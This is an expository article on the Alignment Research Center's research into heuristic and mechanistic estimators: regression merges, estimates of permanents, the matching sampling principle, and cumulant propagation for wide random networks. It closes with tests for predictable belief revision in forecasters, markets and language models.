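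For example, take the two clauses "x or y or z" and "not-x or y or z". The first structure has 2³ = 8 pairings and the second has 7² = 49. The formula fails only when y and z are both false, which rules out two of the eight assignments, so K is 6. The weights are about 0.28 and 0.97. With hundreds of variables and clauses, nobody knows an efficient way to find K. Even deciding whether K is zero amounts to deciding whether the formula has any solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

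The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two arguments, so it leaves open whether some other combination could be both accurate and easy to compute. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can take any two pairing structures and produce an efficient estimator that is 1-accurate, self-accurate and accurate with respect to both. They also conjecture that no efficient heuristic estimator can be self-accurate and accurate with respect to all pairing structures. This second conjecture is somewhat stronger, because the arguments given to a heuristic estimator could include advice on how to merge them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such advice would help, since the estimator would seem to need separate advice for every pair of arguments.

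Error orthogonality might be easier to satisfy here, because it depends on the estimator's own estimate of the correlation. An estimator that cannot count the solutions could treat the clauses as independent. Each clause is true for 7/8 of the assignments, so it would estimate K as 8 × 7/8 × 7/8 = 6.125 and use weights of about 0.26 and 0.97. Its estimate of the correlation between its error and each argument would be zero, even though the actual correlation over the distribution is not exactly zero. So the hardness theorem is an obstacle to exact accuracy, but it does not directly apply to ARC's two rules.

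### Approximate merges by sampling

Christiano and colleagues also tried a weaker standard. An estimate is approximately X-accurate if the best correction from adding a multiple of X is small compared with the estimate. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, for instance, the root mean square of the correction can be at most a tenth of that of the estimate. They also require the estimate to pass this test with the estimate itself as X. Otherwise, adding a large amount of random noise to an estimate would make any correction look small by comparison.

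The algorithm estimates the overlaps by drawing random pairings from one structure and checking how many belong to the other. It then runs the regression with these estimates. This works much better than drawing random covariance tables and averaging the product of the two arguments. For example, if both arguments are the same product of twenty independent standard normal variables, their product has mean 1 but variance 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion.

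The number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε²σ⁴), where σ is the smallest singular value of the arguments' correlation matrix. σ measures how close the arguments are to being redundant. It is 1 if they are all uncorrelated and 0 if one is a weighted sum of the others. For two arguments, σ is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so it is 1/2 for A₁ and A₂, whose correlation is 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm's stopping rule requires about 7.7 million draws even for this small example.

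The running time can be far longer. Suppose two structures have a billion pairings each and share all but one of them. Then σ is one billionth, and 1/σ⁴ is 10³⁶. But a plain average of the two arguments is almost exactly accurate, which makes this pair easy to merge, so the long running time reflects a weakness of the algorithm.

Merging is harder when many arguments are nearly redundant as a group. The correct weights can then be exponentially large, which magnifies small errors in the estimated overlaps. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, might avoid the dependence on σ. Christiano and colleagues expect its estimate to be approximately accurate with respect to each argument, but not necessarily self-accurate. They left open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve both properties.

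### Three estimates of a permanent

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all n! products that can be formed by multiplying n entries, with exactly one from each row and one from each column. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The permanent is hard to calculate for large matrices, although the determinant, which differs only in its signs (ad − bc in this case), is easy to calculate.

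If we choose one of the n! selections at random, the permanent equals n! times the expected product. The presumption of independence gives three ways to estimate this expectation.

- *Row sum.* Take one entry at random from each row, as if the choice of column in one row had nothing to do with the choice in another. The estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums.
- *Column sum.* Do the same with the columns. The estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the column sums.
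- *Matrix sum.* Take all n entries at random from anywhere in the matrix. The estimate is n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the sum of all entries.

For a 2 × 2 matrix, these become

row sum = (a + b)(c + d)/2

column sum = (a + c)(b + d)/2

matrix sum = (a + b + c + d)²/8

The row-sum estimate wrongly allows two entries from the same column, and the column-sum estimate allows two from the same row. The matrix-sum estimate allows both, and also allows the same entry twice.

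Christiano and colleagues test these estimates on matrices whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The row-sum estimate is the average permanent of all the matrices made by shuffling the entries within each row, so it is the best estimate for someone who knows which numbers are in each row but not their order. This makes it accurate with respect to anything calculated from that information, including itself and the matrix-sum estimate. The matrix-sum estimate is not 1-accurate when n is even, because it is then never negative, although the permanent averages zero.

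The regression weights for merging all three have an explicit formula for every n. For 2 × 2 matrices, the result is

row sum + column sum − matrix sum + 1/2

The first two estimates overlap, much as A₁ and A₂ did, and subtracting the third corrects for the overlap. The 1/2 cancels the average of the matrix-sum estimate. Each step of the merge lowers the expected squared error.

| Estimate | Expected squared error |
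|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| row sum | 1 |
| column sum | 1 |
| (2/3)(row sum + column sum) | 2/3 |
| row sum + column sum − matrix sum + 1/2 | 1/2 |

### A negative estimate for a nonnegative matrix

Now take the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). Its permanent is 0. The row-sum and column-sum estimates are both 0 as well, because one row and one column add up to zero. The matrix-sum estimate is 4²/8 = 2. The regression merge therefore gives

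0 + 0 − 2 + 1/2 = −1.5

A permanent is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, so it cannot be negative if all the entries are nonnegative. The problem remains without the zeros. If we replace each of them with 0.1, the permanent is 0.41 and the merged estimate is about −0.99.

The Alignment Research Center allows an estimator to start out with unreasonable estimates, including this negative one. But once someone points out that the permanent of a nonnegative matrix cannot be negative, there should be a sensible way to correct the estimate. Respect for proofs requires an argument that makes this correction, and the argument should not make the merged estimate less accurate.

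Raising the negative estimates to zero would violate 1-accuracy, because it would raise the average estimate without changing the average permanent. Christiano and colleagues also consider returning one fixed number for every nonnegative matrix and a readjusted regression estimate for all others. With the right numbers, this might satisfy every formal condition. They reject it because it would ignore all three estimates whenever the matrix is nonnegative, which seems to them a mistake.

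The choice of distribution is partly responsible. Only one in 16 random 2 × 2 matrices has no negative entry, and only about one in 33 million 5 × 5 matrices does. Regression minimizes the average error over all matrices, so the nonnegative ones barely affect its weights.

### Corrections that multiply

For nonnegative matrices, there is a more natural way to merge the three estimates:

row sum × column sum / matrix sum

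One can read this as two successive corrections. The matrix-sum estimate does not account for the entries having to come from different rows. Multiplying it by (row sum / matrix sum) corrects for this and gives the row-sum estimate. Multiplying by (column sum / matrix sum) then makes the same correction for columns.

For matrices of 0s and 1s, the formula also follows from a presumption of independence. Suppose we draw n entries at random from anywhere in the matrix. Let s be the probability that they are all 1s, r the probability that they are all 1s from different rows, and k the probability that they are all 1s from different columns. Given that they are all 1s, the chance that the rows differ is r/s and the chance that the columns differ is k/s. If we presume these events are independent, the probability that the entries are all 1s from different rows and different columns is s × (r/s)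 × (k/s) = rk/s. Converting this probability into a permanent gives the formula above.

This merge is never negative for a nonnegative matrix, and it correctly gives 0 for the matrix with a single 4, but it is not accurate. The table compares it with a regression merge over all sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, taken as equally likely. The regression estimate for this distribution is (26 × row sum + 26 × column sum − 36 × matrix sum + 5)/17.

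| Position of the 1s | Number of matrices | Permanent | Row × column / matrix | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.29 |
| a single 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| two in one row or column | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two on a diagonal | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| three | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| four | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.18 |

The multiplicative merge is sometimes too low and never too high, so its errors cannot average zero. For example, it is too low when both 1s lie on a diagonal, because two draws from different rows are then certain to come from different columns, but the estimate treats this as a matter of chance. The merge is worse with normally distributed entries, because their sum can be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by its square produces values so large that their average is not finite.

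None of the regression estimates in the table is negative, so estimates can be both accurate and nonnegative for this small family. This does not extend outside the family, where the same weights give an estimate of about −3.9 for the matrix with a single 4.

Some of the trouble also comes from the matrix-sum estimate, which can use an entry twice. Christiano and colleagues describe a variant, the unique-sum estimate, that draws n different entries. Using it in the multiplicative merge brings that merge closer to self-accuracy, but not all the way. In an additive merge of 2 × 2 matrices, the variant removes the error completely:

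2 × row sum + 2 × column sum − 3 × unique sum = ad + bc

No weighted sum of these three estimates is exact for 3 × 3 matrices, because the unique-sum estimate then includes products with two entries from one row and two from one column, and the other two estimates have no terms that could cancel them. The small example therefore shows the conflict clearly but exaggerates how easily a better third estimate could resolve it.

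### Which permanents and hafnians are hard to approximate

How hard it is to approximate a permanent depends on the kind of matrix, so the Alignment Research Center's 2024 statement that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot even be approximated efficiently is too broad. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s. But in 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an efficient randomized approximation for every matrix without negative entries. Their method is very likely to come within any chosen percentage of the true value, such as 1%. *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time for an n × n matrix to roughly n³ steps, from about n⁶ for the best earlier method.

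An efficient way to approximate hafnians took longer to find. For a symmetric matrix of 0s and 1s, the hafnian counts the ways to split a group into compatible pairs. In September 2026 OpenAI published an efficient randomized approximation for this count, and *A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings* (Liu and Meng, 2026) gave a shorter proof that it works. *Diffuse Gaussian Truncation For Deterministic Approximate Counting* (Yi, 2026) achieved a similar result without randomness for hafnians and permanents of matrices whose relevant entries all lie between some fixed positive number and 1.

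The hardness result that Christiano and colleagues cite concerns positive semidefinite matrices, the kind that can serve as covariance matrices. Their permanents are never negative, even when some of their entries are. For an n × n matrix of this kind, approximating the permanent to within a factor smaller than about e^(0.577n) is NP-hard. *Optimal e^((γ+o(1))n)-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) gives a method that essentially reaches this limit.

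The matrices in ARC's two tests have independent normal entries of both signs, so none of these algorithms covers them. For the closely related matrices with complex normal entries, Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov conjectured that approximating the permanent is #P-hard, as *Pal's permanent conjecture* (2026) explains. *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) established how large such permanents typically are, but the hardness is still a conjecture. The hardness is also still a conjecture for hafnians of random symmetric matrices, according to *Proof of hiding conjecture in Gaussian boson sampling* (2025).

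The new algorithms give an excellent approximation to the permanent of a nonnegative matrix, so someone who only wants that number can ignore all three crude estimates. But ARC used permanents to study how an estimator should combine whatever arguments it receives, and a fast algorithm for one quantity does not answer that question. The theorem about overlapping pairing structures still holds, because it concerns the regression weights, not the hafnian itself.

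### Why ARC rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the two studies that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed. Exact accuracy seems unattainable even for simple arguments about a simple quantity, and they knew of no efficient way to guarantee approximate accuracy. Accuracy is also poorly suited to multiplicative corrections, because the test for it is whether adding something to an estimate would improve it. The arbitrary choice of distribution was already a problem.

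The case against exact accuracy is strong, but the case against accuracy in general is weaker. The hardness theorem covers only the worst case, and its proof uses arguments constructed to encode logical formulas. Arguments that people find in practice may overlap in simpler ways. Nobody has proved either conjecture about nonlinear merges, and an efficient approximate merge may exist. The permanent study doesn't prove that accurate merging is impossible. It shows that one accurate merge gives bad estimates and that one sensible merge is inaccurate, and Christiano and colleagues report only that they found no natural estimator that is both accurate and sensible.

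The studies also don't support iterated estimation and error orthogonality as replacements, since neither tests an estimator against them. Christiano and colleagues still thought that a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they had no version they found satisfactory. They hoped to find a property that, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would rule out unreasonable estimators. During 2024, however, the Alignment Research Center worked mostly on a different approach, activation modelling, which describes the statistical behaviour of the values inside a neural network and uses that description to answer questions about what the network does.

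## Judging estimators by accuracy per unit of computation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did most of the work on the two rules in 2023. By 2025 it was judging estimators by whether they were at least as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation, instead of by whether their answers were consistent with each other.

Random sampling is hard to beat because it requires no understanding of the program. If a program's numerical output on a random input has variance V, then the average of its outputs on N independent random inputs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, however complicated the program is.

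### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 Alignment Research Center post by Eric Neyman and colleagues, sets out the new standard. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. A mechanistic estimator works from the structure of a computation and does not assume that unseen cases resemble sampled ones.

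Let M be a computation with settings θ, such as a neural network with its weights, and let x be a random input. In a simplified form, the principle holds that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, with which an estimator G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of M.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]
- G is mechanistic.

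The first two conditions give the running time and the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² samples.

This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. The final version therefore gives M a second random input, c, which π cannot depend on, and requires the error to be small on average over c. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every c. Averaging over c brings back an average over a distribution of problems, which ARC had disliked in multiaccuracy, but θ can still be the worst possible choice.

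Sampling meets the first two conditions, so the principle is interesting only because of the third, which depends on the word "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of that word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 ARC post, explains it mainly by what it rules out. One may not conclude that a network's average error is low because it was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples.

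The argument for the principle is that a result too unusual to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can describe. Suppose a rough calculation predicts that a boolean circuit outputs 1 on half its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A mechanistic estimator could detect it in two ways. The circuit may use the same input in several places, which creates correlations that π can identify. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on 1/8 of inputs, but a calculation that misses the repeated x₂ gives 1/16. Alternatively, only ten of the input bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π can identify the ten bits, and the estimator can evaluate the circuit on every combination itself.

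With time for only 512 checks, the estimator should assume that half of the other 512 combinations are ones. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's. Because this gain is modest, ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general, though it expects much larger gains where there is more structure to use. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million events, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

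### A sum of plus and minus ones

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference with a question about whole numbers. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Thus λ(10) is +1, since 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Let N be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The task is to estimate the average

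S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N))/N

If there is time to calculate λ for only m numbers, a sampler adds up the m values and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator adds up the same values but divides by N, because its assumptions are that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Under these assumptions, the unseen values average zero whatever the seen ones are.

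For the numbers 1 to 20, λ is +1 eight times and −1 twelve times, for a total of −4. A sampler who happened to draw these twenty numbers would estimate S as −4/20, or −0.2. The mechanistic estimate is −4/2³⁰, or about −0.000000004. It would still be mechanistic if the twenty numbers were chosen at random, because the distinction depends on how the estimator treats the numbers it has not checked.

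If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the expected squared errors after checking m different numbers are

mechanistic: (N − m)/N²

sampling: (N − m)/(mN)

Sampling's is N/m times larger. With 10,000 numbers checked, sampling is typically off by about 0.01 and the mechanistic estimator by about 0.00003.

The mechanistic estimator loses this advantage if its presumption is false. For a function that is +1 everywhere, a sampler gets the right answer at once, while the mechanistic estimator still gives 100/N after a hundred checks. ARC accepts this, holding that such a pattern must have a short explanation and that the estimator should change its answer when given one. But a hundred +1s in a row are good reason to suspect a pattern before finding the explanation, and the mechanistic estimator cannot act on that suspicion.

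Mathematicians can partly check the presumption for the Liouville function. They have long known that the function's average tends to zero, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. According to a footnote in the June post, the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values is not much larger than √N, roughly as with coin tosses. But a small sum does not by itself show that the values are uncorrelated. A sequence that alternates between +1 and −1 also has a small sum, though each value determines the next.

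### Terms judged to be uncorrelated

The principle does not require iterated estimation or error orthogonality, but the mechanistic estimator of S satisfies both. Under its presumption that the unchecked values average zero, its estimate has no expected drift. Its error comes entirely from those values, which it treats as uncorrelated with the checked ones, so the expected product of its error and its estimate is zero.

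On the same presumption, the sampler's error times the sampler's estimate averages 1/N − 1/m, which is negative, so a high estimate is a sign of an overestimate. A sampler who thinks the seen values are representative would disagree, but would also expect no drift, so we cannot use the two rules to decide which view is right. The same difference appears in the square-root example, where the estimate after a first digit of 5 was 90.5 and a sampler would have estimated 20 × 5 = 100.

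The Alignment Research Center says that many of its mechanistic algorithms build the final estimate from terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no correlation between them. It also hopes to make networks safer. Examining simple pieces one at a time is not enough, because a dangerous behaviour could be spread across many neurons that each look harmless. The pieces also have to be unrelated, so that they cannot combine to produce a behaviour that none of them shows alone.

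Estimating a sum can be almost trivial when its terms are uncorrelated. The permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s is a sum of n! products, any two of which are uncorrelated. An estimator can calculate as many products as time allows and count the rest as zero, as with λ. In a matrix of random 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) reports that its method for these permanents still performs much worse than sampling.

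That post also uses orthogonality to choose what information an estimator should discard. One of its problems is to find the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of each of k random vectors. This probability is the average over directions of a product of k factors, one for each vector. A factor is 1 if the direction lies within 90 degrees of its vector and 0 otherwise. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time, but the exact product soon becomes too complicated to store. After each step, the estimator replaces the product with a simpler function, using an orthogonal projection like the one behind error orthogonality. It uses the known distribution of the remaining factors to keep whatever is likely to matter most once they are multiplied in.

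This seems to be the closest ARC's recent work comes to its earlier coherence conditions. But the projection minimizes average error over random problems, so it resembles the objective approach more than it resembles an estimator's judgement of its own errors.

### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed mechanistic estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The estimator estimates the network's average output when the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution.

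Cumulant propagation does this without running the network on any input. It describes the distribution of the values at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) choose a maximum order K and proceed as follows.

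1. Start with the inputs, which each have mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. At each matrix multiplication, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. A mean is a weighted sum of the earlier means, a covariance is a weighted sum of the earlier covariances, and so on.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a polynomial that fits well where the values are likely to lie. Use it to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, and drop most of those above order K.
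4. Repeat for every layer, and return the mean of the final output.

The approximation enters at the third step. For example, a very small network might apply ReLU to each of two independent inputs, subtract one result from the other, and apply ReLU again. After the first ReLU, each value has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. With K = 2, the method treats this difference as normal and estimates the final mean as √(0.682/2π), or 0.329. The true mean is 0.282. The difference is far from normal because both values are zero a quarter of the time. Including the difference's fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

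Wider layers make the approximation much more accurate, because a sum of many independent quantities is close to normal. If the difference added 128 independent values and subtracted 128 others, the correction from the fourth cumulant would fall from 5% to about 0.04%.

In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, does not shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore handle cumulants with repeated neurons separately and more exactly. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes the next order. When they left out these adjustments, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

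### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and 2 to 12 hidden layers (the layers between input and output), each up to 256 neurons wide. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to average over its inputs, whereas much of the theory of random networks fixes an input and averages over the possible weights.

The main baseline was ordinary random sampling. A second baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo, spreads its sample points more evenly and did between one and ten times better. To find the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion samples through each network. They measured computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. For networks of width 256, the best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling at equal computation as follows.

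| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of fixed depth, their best version of cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of about ε² faster than sampling when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². It needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, which most of the experiments used.

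Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events with a probability below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. ARC wants this kind of estimate for catastrophic outputs, though the event here was only a large number in a random network.

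### Deep, narrow and trained networks

The results get worse with depth because each layer adds to the approximation error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. This would explain why a deep network has to be wide for the estimate to be accurate. In a narrow network, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

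Mikewins, an ARC researcher who worked on the project, has suggested in online comments why estimators might still beat sampling in deep networks. In some deep networks, a tiny change in the input has a huge effect on the output. The average then combines so many nearly independent regions that it is extremely close to zero, so answering zero can beat sampling unless the computational budget is enormous. In others, changes in the input fade layer by layer, so linear approximations should work well in the later layers. Networks on the border between the two are harder, and the argument for them is only a rough calculation. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

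Training is the more serious obstacle, since the average output of a random network has little practical use. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method drops most high-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) suggests giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and updating that advice at each training step, but nobody has yet made this work for trained networks in general. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Even on random networks, the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not tuned them for hardware.

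### Can structure always beat sampling?

*Returning to ARC* (Paul Christiano, 2026) describes a bolder conjecture, that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with computation than the best empirical method. ARC has since found a limit to such claims. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring estimators by their cumulative squared error. This total is infinite for sampling, because the squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A mechanistic estimator with a finite total would be faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor.

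Hilton and colleagues found estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling. Christiano's conjecture looks too strong if sampling is the best empirical method for the counterexample.

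### What the new standard does about drift

A test against sampling compares estimates with true values, so it can catch a bad starting assumption that the two rules allow. In the earlier example of sums of twenty random digits, one estimator correctly assumes that unseen digits average 4.5, and another wrongly assumes that they average 7. A sampler multiplies the average of the seen digits by twenty. The expected squared errors of all three are as follows.

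| Digits checked | Assumes 4.5 | Assumes 7 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156.75 | 2,413 | 3,135 |
| 2 | 148.5 | 2,173.5 | 1,485 |
| 5 | 123.75 | 1,530 | 495 |

From the second digit on, the estimator that assumes 7 does worse than sampling because its estimates drift predictably. After two digits, it is too high by 45 on average, which contributes 45² = 2,025 of its expected squared error of 2,173.5.

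After one digit, however, the same estimator beats sampling, even though its estimate is too high by 47.5 on average. An estimator can therefore pass the test with a large, predictable error as long as sampling does worse. The test also doesn't require estimates of different quantities to agree. The 2022 version of cumulant propagation sometimes gave a negative estimate for a square, and a method with that fault could still meet ARC's new standard if its errors were small enough on average.

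## Measuring predictable revision in forecasters and language models

Nobody has built a general heuristic estimator, but people, markets and language models make estimates and revise them. With enough past forecasts, researchers can check whether the revisions were predictable. However, the martingale property concerns what a forecaster expects to happen, which researchers can't read directly from a record of past forecasts.

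### Steady revisions in one direction

Forecasters have argued online about whether rational forecasts can move steadily in one direction. Some think that good forecasts should follow a random walk, and that people whose forecasts creep upwards for years should have raised them sharply at the start. Others reply that a likely small change one way can balance an unlikely large one the other way, as with the coin from the drawer.

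When a question has a deadline, the forecast is often likely to fall even though its expected change is zero. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of the next ten weeks, if it has not happened already. The chance that it happens at all is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. After one week without the event, it is 37.0%. The forecast has a 95% chance of falling next week, but the 5% chance of a jump to 100% exactly offsets the likely fall. About 60% of such questions will show ten falls in a row.

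Steady movement can also appear when forecasts are examined after the answer is known. As with the two-headed coin, a rational credence in a true statement rises on average, so a question that resolved "yes" will usually show more upward than downward movement. This makes it easy to mistake overconfidence for foresight. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a bolder forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards her forecast. Yet her average squared error is 0.098, worse than the 0.090 for the crowd's original forecasts.

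Sluggish forecasters produce steady paths, but good ones can too, so a steady path on one question is only weak evidence of a fault. Telling the two kinds of forecaster apart takes many questions, including those where the trend suddenly reversed.

### Two tests

The simplest test takes many forecasts and fits a line that predicts each revision, Δb, from the earlier estimate, b:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

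If revisions average zero at every level of b, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, and a negative slope means that the two tend to converge. With a slope of 0.1, the average revision is 6 points higher for a forecast of 80% than for a forecast of 20%. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who move only part of the way because they are reluctant to depart from their last forecast. Using the previous revision in place of b can detect this habit.

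Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a second test, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. If someone's belief in an event is π, they measure her uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. If her belief changes to π′, the movement is (π′ − π)². Multiplying out the terms gives

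(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The first factor on the right is fixed once we know π, and the second averages to zero under the martingale property, so expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If she eventually learns the answer, her total expected movement equals her starting uncertainty.

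In an example from their 2019 working paper, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability she gives to both being heads. She starts at 25%, so her average movement should be 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The table also shows two people who update differently, with the movement in brackets.

| Tosses | Bayesian | Overreacts to a first head | Ignores the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
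| heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% (5/16) | 25%, 75%, 100% (5/16) | 25%, 25%, 100% (9/16) |
| heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% (5/16) | 25%, 75%, 0% (13/16) | 25%, 25%, 0% (1/16) |
| tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% (1/16) | 25%, 0%, 0% (1/16) | 25%, 25%, 0% (1/16) |
| tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% (1/16) | 25%, 0%, 0% (1/16) | 25%, 25%, 0% (1/16) |
| Average movement | 3/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

The person who overreacts moves 67% too much. The person who ignores the first toss passes the test.

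Both tests average over real outcomes, so they are closer to ARC's objective approach than to iterated estimation. A forecaster who starts from a mistaken belief and updates it flawlessly expects no drift but can still fail the tests. A failure shows that the forecaster's beliefs do not fit the questions in the sample, but not whether the starting belief or the updating was at fault.

### People, algorithms and markets

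Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Reporting errors could produce this result only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among people who gave an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

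In simple models, excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from forgetting part of the earlier evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

The baseball website FanGraphs showed the opposite error. Its algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% less than uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin note that the algorithm is still calibrated. The gap may arise because the algorithm uses information and later discards it. For example, it may use only the current score and not how the teams reached it. As with the diner who will forget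 the spaghetti, each later estimate may lack information that an earlier one included.

On the betting exchange Betfair, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6% across 286,257 sporting events, or by 1.2% without the smallest trades. Prices overreacted early in games and underreacted later, even though the average looks nearly rational. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that live prices on the prediction market Kalshi respond only partly to events in a game. The size of the shortfall predicts how the price will drift over the next five minutes.

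Some revisions are predictable only to people with information the forecaster lacks. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared Kalshi prices with the National Blend of Models, an official US forecast. When the two disagreed, the official forecast tended to move towards the market at its next hourly update. In Chicago, when the official forecast changed by 1°F, the market's estimate moved by only 0.007°F afterwards, which suggests that traders already had the information. The official forecast may still use its own data well. Iterated estimation likewise requires only that revisions be unpredictable from the arguments the estimator already has.

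### Language models that continue a sequence

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether this behaves like Bayesian updating. They gave models the results of 50 biased coin tosses and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so a model's later predictions should on average match its first one.

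This test is the closest of these to iterated estimation because it averages over the model's own predictions. Falck and colleagues also checked whether later drift depended on values the model had already generated. They compared both results with those of a Bayesian reference model.

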